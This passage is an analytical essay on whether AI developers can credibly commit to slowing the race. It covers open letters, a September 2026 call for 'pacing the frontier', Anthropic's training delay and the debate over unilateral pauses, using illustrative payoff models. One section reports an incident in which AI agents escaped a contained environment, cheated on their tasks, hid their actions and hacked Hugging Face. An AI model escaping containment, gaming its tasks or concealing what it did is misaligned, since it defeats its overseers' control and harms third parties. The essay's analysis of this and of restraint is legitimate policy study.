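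The three men had probably known roughly what the others thought. Once their names were on the same list, each also knew that the others knew his view, and their employees and governments knew this too. None could easily claim afterwards that his rivals had never taken the danger seriously. The list was a small step towards common knowledge of the risks, which Abraham and colleagues, in RAND's study of the race, thought the American and Chinese governments would need.

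But the signatories didn't say how likely they thought extinction was or what they would give up to prevent it. They made no promises and didn't even call for a slowdown. Someone who fears AI may want to slow everyone down, or may hurry to build it before a less careful rival does, as Altman had proposed in 2015. The signatures were consistent with both plans, so they gave a rival little reason to expect restraint.

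Even an explicit call for restraint may reveal little about what the speaker will do because, as Aumann argued of such statements generally, the speaker may gain from being believed either way. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that same month. He may have sincerely wanted a pause, but a new competitor would also have gained from one.

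The October 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, was more specific. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Tens of thousands of members of the public also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

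The new common knowledge here was mainly political. A politician who privately worried about superintelligence could now see prominent people on both the left and the right saying so, and could see that other politicians had noticed. In Kuran's terms, speaking up had become a little safer. But the signatories didn't include the people who would have to stop, and most were outsiders who couldn't stop anything themselves. In calling for restraint, they were like the doves in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Their best hope was to persuade governments to pass a law, which would change the payoffs so that restraint didn't depend on trust between the companies.

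### What would make a promise believable

One remedy is to penalize a developer that promises restraint and then races. If the developer lies and its rival believes the promise, the developer gets 3 minus the penalty, compared with the 2 it would get by racing openly. A penalty of more than 1 therefore makes the lie unprofitable, so the rival can take the promise as a sign that the developer intends to hold back. The developer might still race if it came to expect the rival to race. A penalty of more than 2 removes that possibility too, because restraint then gives the developer a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Few companies would accept such a penalty unless their rivals did the same, which is one attraction of promises that apply only if others make them too.

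A public statement can also hurt the speaker without a formal penalty. In Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a state that feels threatened can back down or stand firm, but it can also mobilise its troops or try to drain the other side's resources. A threat can therefore provoke a harmful response even when making it requires no sacrifice, and this gives others a reason to take it seriously. A company that announces a slowdown may likewise lose investors and ambitious staff, even if it later speeds up again. Its rivals should give the announcement more weight than a signature on a statement that its investors will ignore.

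A penalty works only if somebody can detect that the company has broken its promise. Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge against the hydrogen bomb relied on a test being hard to hide, whereas Nixon couldn't prove that he had given up biological weapons. Visibility also mattered in Brandts and Cooper's experiments, where firms recovered much less often when employees could see only the lowest effort in the group, because nobody could tell that a colleague had started working harder. Rivals can easily check whether a company has kept a promise to delay a model's release, but a promise to train it more slowly is much harder to check unless the company lets inspectors see how it is using its chips.

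Rivals can also learn from whether a company has kept its earlier promises. The students in Barcelona didn't know who had written each message, so a liar could start over with a clean record, but AI companies deal with the same few competitors for years. In the earlier repeated dilemma, where one side's racing leads to a race in every later round, keeping a promise is worthwhile if each round has more than a one-in-three chance of leading to another. Promises about the next few months of testing are therefore easier to believe than promises about the final step to superintelligence, after which there may be no next round. Companies could use these near-term promises to build a record before they need one.

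## What changed after AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026?

On 12 September 2026, the heads of four competing AI developers said within nine hours of each other that their industry should slow down. Unlike most people who had signed earlier calls for restraint, they had the power to slow it. Their statements are the closest thing so far to a test of whether talk of an unstoppable race can be reversed, but their effect is hard to isolate because the apparent danger, the politics and the money at stake were all changing at the same time.

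### A statement and an accident

In July more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing it, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

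The leaders who called for a slowdown said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Companies that won't stop alone might still stop together, so his comment doesn't imply that rivals are unresponsive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Sam Altman of OpenAI didn't sign, but in an interview published the same day, he said developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*.

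That summer OpenAI also lost control of a swarm of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes how the agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks, hid what they were doing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small.

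In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. In early September Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

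### Nine hours on a Saturday

In January Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". On 12 September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry had to slow down. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders should confirm that they had. He still didn't want to halt training.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm could take over the entire internet. He also thought a slowdown would be more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from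 studying them. These are all reasons to think that racing is more dangerous or restraint more valuable, but not reasons to trust rivals more.

His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this straight away, whatever its rivals did.
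2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. They would need help from governments, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. From inside, they could check whether a company was really training its models more slowly. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

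Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, posted "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought the details needed work. Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

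The endorsements committed the four men to very little. None of them said how much he would slow down or for how long. Altman said OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators, but Musk's endorsement was only three words long, and Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres.

Amodei wrote that if the democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore hoped for an agreement with China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises his ranking of possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would be to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree to test models before releasing them, and harder still to set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Even so, he thought each country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast"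 to "only somewhat fast". He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

### Dares and accords

That night David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that the call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to get rules written in their own favour) or an election-season trick.

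A company that wanted rules only to burden its smaller competitors would have little reason to slow down first, so a voluntary slowdown that hurt its business would count against Sacks's suspicion. But a sincere company might still refuse the dare because it didn't trust the others enough. Altman partly accepted the challenge, saying that OpenAI didn't need a new law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety.

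AI shares fell that week, according to Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, who expected the market's reaction to discourage companies from slowing down even if they wanted to. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing, and Altman said it had too much safety work to do. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports Trump's objection that tighter safety rules could help China.

On 29 September, Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (His administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) Amodei later wrote that the accord encouraged measures like his embedded evaluators across the industry. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according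 to Reuters. These measures would make a slowdown easier to verify, but they don't require one.

The White House also took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither would learn from it how fast the other is developing AI. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China had similarly changed their mind.

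### What the companies did next

AI companies kept releasing models. By the end of November, customers could use OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November and Amazon's Ergo on 1 December. These releases don't break any promise. Amodei had said that pacing didn't mean stopping, and the makers of Kimi and Ergo weren't among the four who had spoken up. The releases are also a poor measure of whether anyone slowed down, because a company may have done much of the work on a model months before releasing it.

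The research group METR had better evidence. To its credit, Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff. In November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Because the comparison is with the previous year, Anthropic might still have slowed down a little since September. But it was clearly still going very fast, even though its chief executive had called for a slower pace.

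On 30 November, Amodei announced an actual delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic was postponing pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to make the model harder to steal and better aligned with human intentions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the delay could be longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

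Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. He wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

OpenAI's main slowdown was for Astra, which it had announced in August, before any of the September endorsements. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) claimed that safety problems had also set OpenAI back by about six weeks in the autumn, but gave no source. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2 December 2026) that OpenAI "also wants to pace". Google and SpaceX joined the commitment on auditors, but Hassabis and Musk hadn't announced any delay of their own when they endorsed Amodei's essay. It was too early to tell whether Anthropic's delay would influence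 any of these companies.

### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

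The two figures differ so much because Anthropic is continuing its research. While the big training run is on hold, staff can test new methods on smaller models and use what they learn when the run begins. In a footnote quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that this would let the company make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Lifland's figures imply that the research would make up nearly all of the delay.

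The 14-day wait could have a larger effect, though it sounds smaller, because it applies again each time a new model is ready to help build the next. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how long such a rule would delay two milestones if developers followed it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
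|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5–5 months later |

These figures are very uncertain. The second row is also based on the rule starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model, which Lifland considers generous. But Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is usually 6 to 12 months at most, and even a five-month delay would fit within that if the lead is near the top of the range or at least hasn't shrunk. By Amodei's own reasoning, then, American companies could go a good deal slower than Anthropic has promised to without losing their lead. Lifland wants a longer slowdown than that. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so China would have to slow down too.

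Readers of StanislavKrym's post also asked whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models, and so would be using its computing power for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators are better placed to settle this than anyone outside the company, if they are free to publish what they find.

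### The shares went up

Anthropic announced the delay only 11 days after going public. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, closing at $106.45. This was surprising because executives have often said that investors would punish a company for slowing down.

Anthropic's 16% rise may have had causes other than the delay. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, notes that the shares had dropped below their initial price of $83 the week before, which probably attracted bargain hunters. Technology shares in general also rose that day, with Google's parent company up 7.4%. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in a type of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which may have impressed investors more than the delay did.

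Still, a company can evidently announce a six-week delay without its share price collapsing. This suggests that restraint is less financially damaging than Martin had feared, at least for a company near the front. It also makes the announcement less convincing to rivals. The reassignment of 100 employees is probably better evidence for them, since moving people away from building models slows a company down regardless of how investors react.

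### The beliefs that survived

In the November essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". If he believed that everyone else would join a pause, he might drop the first objection but keep the second, so even perfect trust between the companies might not persuade him. He gave three reasons against a pause, and only one of them, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, depends on what rivals do. The other two were that AI will bring great benefits and that he thinks it can be built safely.

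Martin sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. Nothing that happened in September challenged this claim of arrival. He writes that people who hold it consider an indefinite pause impractical but think pacing might allow enough time to put safeguards in place. The executives could therefore change their minds about slowing down and still be just as sure that advanced AI was coming.

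The claim that rivals won't respond to restraint did weaken. Martin says the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough to get them to slow down, they are in a stag hunt instead.

Amodei described one way rivals already respond to Anthropic's practices. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice, "almost without fail". He has an obvious interest in this being true, since it is his justification for running a company at the frontier. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz accepts that the recruiting effect is real but doubts that it outweighs the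 harm, because Anthropic's lead pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to imitate its safety practices.

### Why they said it, and what would happen next

One possible explanation is that expectations changed. The July statement had shown employees how many people at rival companies shared their worries, and each endorsement on 12 September made the next one less risky. This explains the timing well, because the executives had known about the Hugging Face incident for weeks and nothing new about the danger came to light between 10 a.m. and 7 p.m. that Saturday. It explains the companies' actions less well than their statements. OpenAI slowed Astra before the endorsements, and Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as a way to hold itself to a higher standard, not as its side of a bargain.

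Those two decisions make more sense if the companies had become more afraid of their own models, which is also the reason Amodei gave in September. Fear may have turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as in the RAND model, and the public statements may then have made joint restraint seem possible. But this explanation doesn't easily account for such a small response. Someone who thought a swarm of agents might seize the internet within a year would presumably want a delay of more than three days.

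The least flattering explanation is that the companies wanted to influence laws that were coming anyway. Midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI outright. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The biggest developers were already lobbying for regulation in July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted at the time that they had the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups would struggle. Berkowitz also reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic.

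The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* calls this kind of accusation "a charge, not a proven motive", and some of Amodei's requests would be odd for a company trying to protect itself. He wants the government to be able to block a company's internal training runs as well as its releases. He also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But a company hoping to shape the law would also have a reason to take a few modest steps first to look credible, and Anthropic's 14 days are well short of the 60 to 90 it recommends.

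The explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If expectations changed, other developers should match Anthropic's delay or waiting period without being forced to, but quickly abandon this restraint once one of them visibly does. If fear is the main cause, companies should slow down after accidents and worrying test results, whether or not their rivals do, and speed up again after a quiet year. If companies were mostly trying to shape regulation, their voluntary steps should stay small and their interest fade once Congress has passed a law or given up.

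The first evidence may come in January, when a new Congress meets and Anthropic has to decide whether its next model is safe enough to train. If Anthropic waits longer because its own test results are still worrying, that would point to fear, but waiting because OpenAI or Google has agreed to wait too would be much better evidence that the companies' expectations of each other had changed.

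## Can one developer's restraint break the expectation of a race?

Anthropic delayed its next model without a promise from any rival to do the same. Whether rivals follow a step like that depends on whether they can see it and what they would gain by following.

### Going first

In the stag hunt between two developers, each got 4 if both restrained, 2 if both raced, 3 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone. Now suppose developer A chooses first and B sees A's choice before making its own. If A restrains, B gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so it restrains. If A races, B races too. A therefore gets 4 by restraining and 2 by racing.

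In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 5 for racing alone and 4 if both hold back. If A held back, B would therefore race, and A would get 0.

A may not know which payoffs B has. Suppose A thinks there is a probability g that B has the stag hunt payoffs. Holding back first is then worth 4g to A on average and racing is worth 2, so A should hold back first if g is above 50%. Once B sees A hold back, A no longer has to worry that B wants to do the same but doesn't trust A. If B might miss A's restraint and assume that A is racing, A also has to consider the probability that B sees it. When g is 80%, that probability must be above 62.5% for A to hold back first.

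A can also limit its losses with a trial period. Suppose the competition lasts 24 months and the payoffs build up evenly. A holds back for three months, then goes back to racing if B hasn't joined. If B never joins, A ends up with 1.75 instead of 2. If B joins after the three months, A gets 3.5. The trial is worth running if the chance that B will join is greater than one in seven.

A's threat to resume racing gives B a reason to join in restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. If A's restraint were permanent, B could earn 5 by racing throughout. If it is only a trial, B would earn about 2.4 by racing throughout and about 4 by joining. B would still be tempted to cheat in the last few months, when A would have little time to respond. If both knew exactly when the competition would end, each might expect the other to cheat in the last month and so cheat a month earlier, and the same reasoning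 could then apply to every earlier month.

In this example, developer A loses little from a failed trial only because the payoffs build up evenly. If a three-month lead were enough to win for good, developer A could lose everything from a failed trial.

### The argument over SURA

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started a public argument about unilateral restraint with his essay *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his term for the view that companies worried about AI should stop regardless of what their rivals do, that their employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that worried countries should restrict AI even if others race on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his complaint that this leaves "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

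Alexander isn't against pauses. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a later reply in which he gives his order of preference. His first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. His second is a pause among the companies that take the danger most seriously. If neither happens, he falls back on what he calls Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) roughly like this:

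1. The careful companies race, and widen their lead over the careless ones as much as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the careless companies catch up.

As Mowshowitz understands him, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of a good outcome depends on Plan C. If the careful companies stopped now, they would have no lead to use.

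Buterin replies that Plan C is much the same as openly racing for dominance. In both cases, a company reasons that it should build powerful AI first because the technology is dangerous and the company is one of the good guys. He appeals to a rule he learned partly from Alexander's own essays, which is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Since most companies think they are the good guys, a plan for the good guys to speed up is likely to make everyone speed up.

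Alexander could answer that some companies really are more careful, whatever the others think of themselves, but a rival watching the first step of Plan C would see only a company going as fast as it can. The companies would then have to trust one another at the most dangerous moment, after years of giving each other reasons for distrust. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that his "Race to the Top" instead means setting an example that market pressure leads others to copy, though a competitor might find it hard to distinguish this from trying to beat careless companies to the technology.

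Alexander also compares stopping alone to Ukraine surrendering because war is evil, or to a country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. In one of Pace's comparisons, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that stopped the cartels would presumably arrest the citizens too.

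The two men disagree about how dangerous it would be for the better side to win. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't risk wiping out Ukraine, but an AI that a careful company built in a hurry might still kill everyone, including the company's staff.

Mowshowitz is closer to Alexander than the title of his post suggests. He accepts that humanity may have to manage without a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects, without being sure, that reasonable calls for companies to stop will help even under Plan C. He also says that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to carry on.

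### A pause with a way out

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea, and describes a better one in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). In this version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff involved to safety research and products instead of firing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company starts training again.

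This is the trial period from the example, in which a company defines the pause for itself. Irving sees that as an advantage because the company can fit the pause to its own teams and projects without first negotiating a definition that suits everyone. It can adapt the definition later if others join.

Alexander had made a similar complaint himself. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter of a pause proposes that America and China pause together, but the opponent keeps replying as if only America would pause.

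Irving doubts that it is easier to get a company to promise to pause if its rivals do, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what other companies are doing and why, which companies seldom do. Suppose company A makes this promise, and company B then postpones a training run by six weeks, moves a hundred people to safety work and continues its research. A's managers would probably prefer to say that B hasn't paused, and they could defend that answer.

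Irving's plan doesn't avoid this problem entirely, since the company still has to decide at the end whether anyone has followed. But by then its rivals will have seen it pause, rather than only heard it promise to.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project recommend something similar for a whole country. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. China's response to the pause would be better evidence about its intentions than anything available now.

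### Quitting as a form of restraint

Employees can act without waiting for their company. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio addressed researchers at frontier developers. He accepted that they have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

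Bengio also rejected the usual reasons for racing, that China mustn't win and that each American company trusts only itself to deploy AI morally. He thinks neither country, nor any company, is prepared to build it safely. He quoted Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, on colleagues who stayed because they had "accepted that the whole race is happening" and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. If Coxon is right, the belief that the race couldn't be stopped was helping the companies keep employees who feared it.

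A resignation shows colleagues and the public that at least one insider thought the danger was serious enough to quit over. It doesn't slow the company much by itself, and if only the most cautious people leave, the company may become more reckless. This is one of Alexander's objections to SURA. The risk is smaller if the people who leave find other ways to influence the company. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he was moving to METR, which evaluates how safe companies' systems are. Bengio was recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he runs, which is trying to build safer AI and, he wrote, needs "people like you".

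### What rivals would learn and have to check

A company that wants its rivals to slow down can stop for good, pause for a limited time, promise to stop if others do, or sign an agreement that takes effect only when enough others have signed.

| | What rivals learn | Cost if it fails | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional restraint | The company will hold back even at a loss | Possibly its whole position in the industry | That it has really stopped |
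| Limited pause | It will accept some loss to get others to join | The ground it loses during the pause | That it has stopped, and then whether others have |
| Conditional promise | It says it would stop if others did | Very little | Whether the others have met the condition |
| Threshold agreement | Who has signed and how many more are needed | Very little if too few sign, but more if a signatory cheats | That every signatory is complying |

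The options that require less sacrifice also reveal less about a company's intentions. A conditional promise is easy to make and not binding, so a company that plans to race might make one too. Unconditional restraint is much more convincing, but in a prisoner's dilemma it gives rivals no reason to follow, because the company will hold back whatever they do.

Conditional promises can also fail to end a race. If A promises to stop once B has stopped, and B promises to stop once A has, both can race forever without breaking their word. They need a set date for stopping, or a third party who announces that the conditions have been met and that both must now stop.

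In the earlier example with five developers, restraint was worthwhile only if all five held back, so each had to be about 90% sure that each of the others would. A threshold agreement binds nobody until all five have signed, so if inspectors can enforce it, no developer risks holding back alone.

The threshold is hard to set. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, never have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by only 43 countries, three of which it named, and took effect in 1970, two years after it opened for signature. But if the threshold is low, a developer that expects enough others to sign may stay out and race against rivals who have agreed to hold back. Those rivals may be able to tolerate this if the developer is far behind.

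All four options depend on someone being able to check. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, examined this in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). He uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. He wants countries to start "building the brakes" even if they aren't yet sure they will need them. He argues that anyone who admits that survival might require a long slowdown but refuses to prepare for one is in effect planning to die in that case.

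Chips are the easiest thing to control, because AI needs a lot of them and they come from a small number of suppliers. Research into better algorithms is much harder to monitor. Suppose an agreement limits the computing power used in training runs, but each year researchers find ways to get the same results with a third of the computing power. After two years, a hidden data centre could use one-ninth of the permitted computing power to train a model as capable as the largest one the agreement originally allowed. An agreement can therefore become easier to cheat on over time, even if it begins with good inspections.

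Carlsmith thinks approving further progress would also be harder than stopping it all. To judge whether a new model was safe enough, international inspectors might need to see the algorithms behind it, which participating countries might not want to share with one another. But a slowdown that allows no further progress still leaves the question of when to start again.

Carlsmith also lists ways that restraint could do harm even if everyone complied. It might concentrate power in the few institutions that decide who can build AI, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Researchers might accumulate unused advances, which would arrive all at once when the restrictions ended.

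People disagree about whether AI development could restart after a pause. The pseudonymous blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that much current progress comes from self-reinforcing investment, so a pause would probably lead to a long slump. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of AI staying stopped for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so valuable. The Moon landings show that a feasible technology can stay stopped for decades, but they never had paying customers.

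### Does restraint hand the lead to the careless?

The most common objection to holding back first is that the companies willing to do it are the ones you would want in the lead. A comment on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a warning that a halt by one company "differentially advantages the least responsible actors". Anthropic relied on this old objection when it dropped its promise to pause, and repeated it in June 2026 while calling for a plan to slow or pause AI if systems began improving themselves too quickly, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026).

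Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, explains why a lead might matter. Monitoring a model during training costs money, and so does delaying it when something looks wrong. A company can afford this only if it is ahead of its rivals and has some power over the market. If the leaders paused, he argues, the others would catch up and companies would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says this didn't affect his views.)

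A made-up example shows when this objection holds. Suppose a careful company has a 70% chance of beating a careless one to superintelligence. In a race, the careful company's AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careless company's would have a 50% chance. The total risk of catastrophe is therefore 29%. If both companies slowed down, the risk would be 10%.

If the careful company stops for good and the careless one doesn't, the risk rises to 50%. Stopping therefore reduces the risk only if the careless company is at least 53% likely to join in. But suppose the careful company pauses instead, resuming if necessary, and that this would cut its chance of winning from 70% to 55%. The pause then reduces the risk if the careless company is at least 19% likely to join in.

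The answer also depends on how safe the careful company can make its AI while racing. If the risk from that AI were 40% instead of 20%, the required chances would fall to 18% for stopping and 4% for the limited pause. Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic was partly lucky to avoid an accident as bad as the Hugging Face attack. If he is right, Alexander and Decker are overestimating the benefit of a careful company winning.

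So far we have assumed that the careless company behaves the same way whether or not it has a careful rival. Critics of Plan C doubt this. Mowshowitz, for example, thinks Anthropic's lead pushes its rivals to race, because they can cite it as proof that a race is on and its latest model gives them a target. If Anthropic stopped, followers that had relied on its work might slow down too.

In the example, the careless company might take more care if it had no competitor. If the risk from its AI then fell from 50% to below 29%, the careful company would make the world safer by stopping, even without any agreement from its rival. If the risk fell only to 40%, stopping alone would still be a mistake.

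Nobody knows which is more realistic, because no leading developer has stopped for long enough to test it. OpenAI's founding in 2015 is some evidence that developers respond to one another, since Altman started it to keep Google from building advanced AI first. But a company that wants the revenue, or wants superintelligence for its own sake, might continue at the same speed even without a careful rival. The reply is also weaker for a careless company close behind several leaders, because if one of them stopped, it would still have the others to chase.

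Anthropic's recent steps are too small to show whether one developer's restraint can break the expectation of a race. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. Even if six more generations of models were to come, waiting 14 days after each would add only 12 weeks. A rival could match that delay with little change to its plans, and ignoring it would not look especially reckless.

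Anthropic could probably give up more of its lead without losing its influence. Amodei says in a footnote that responsible practices still spread to some extent from a company that isn't in front, though less powerfully. If Anthropic dropped to second place, its rivals could no longer point out that the company most worried about AI was also leading the race.
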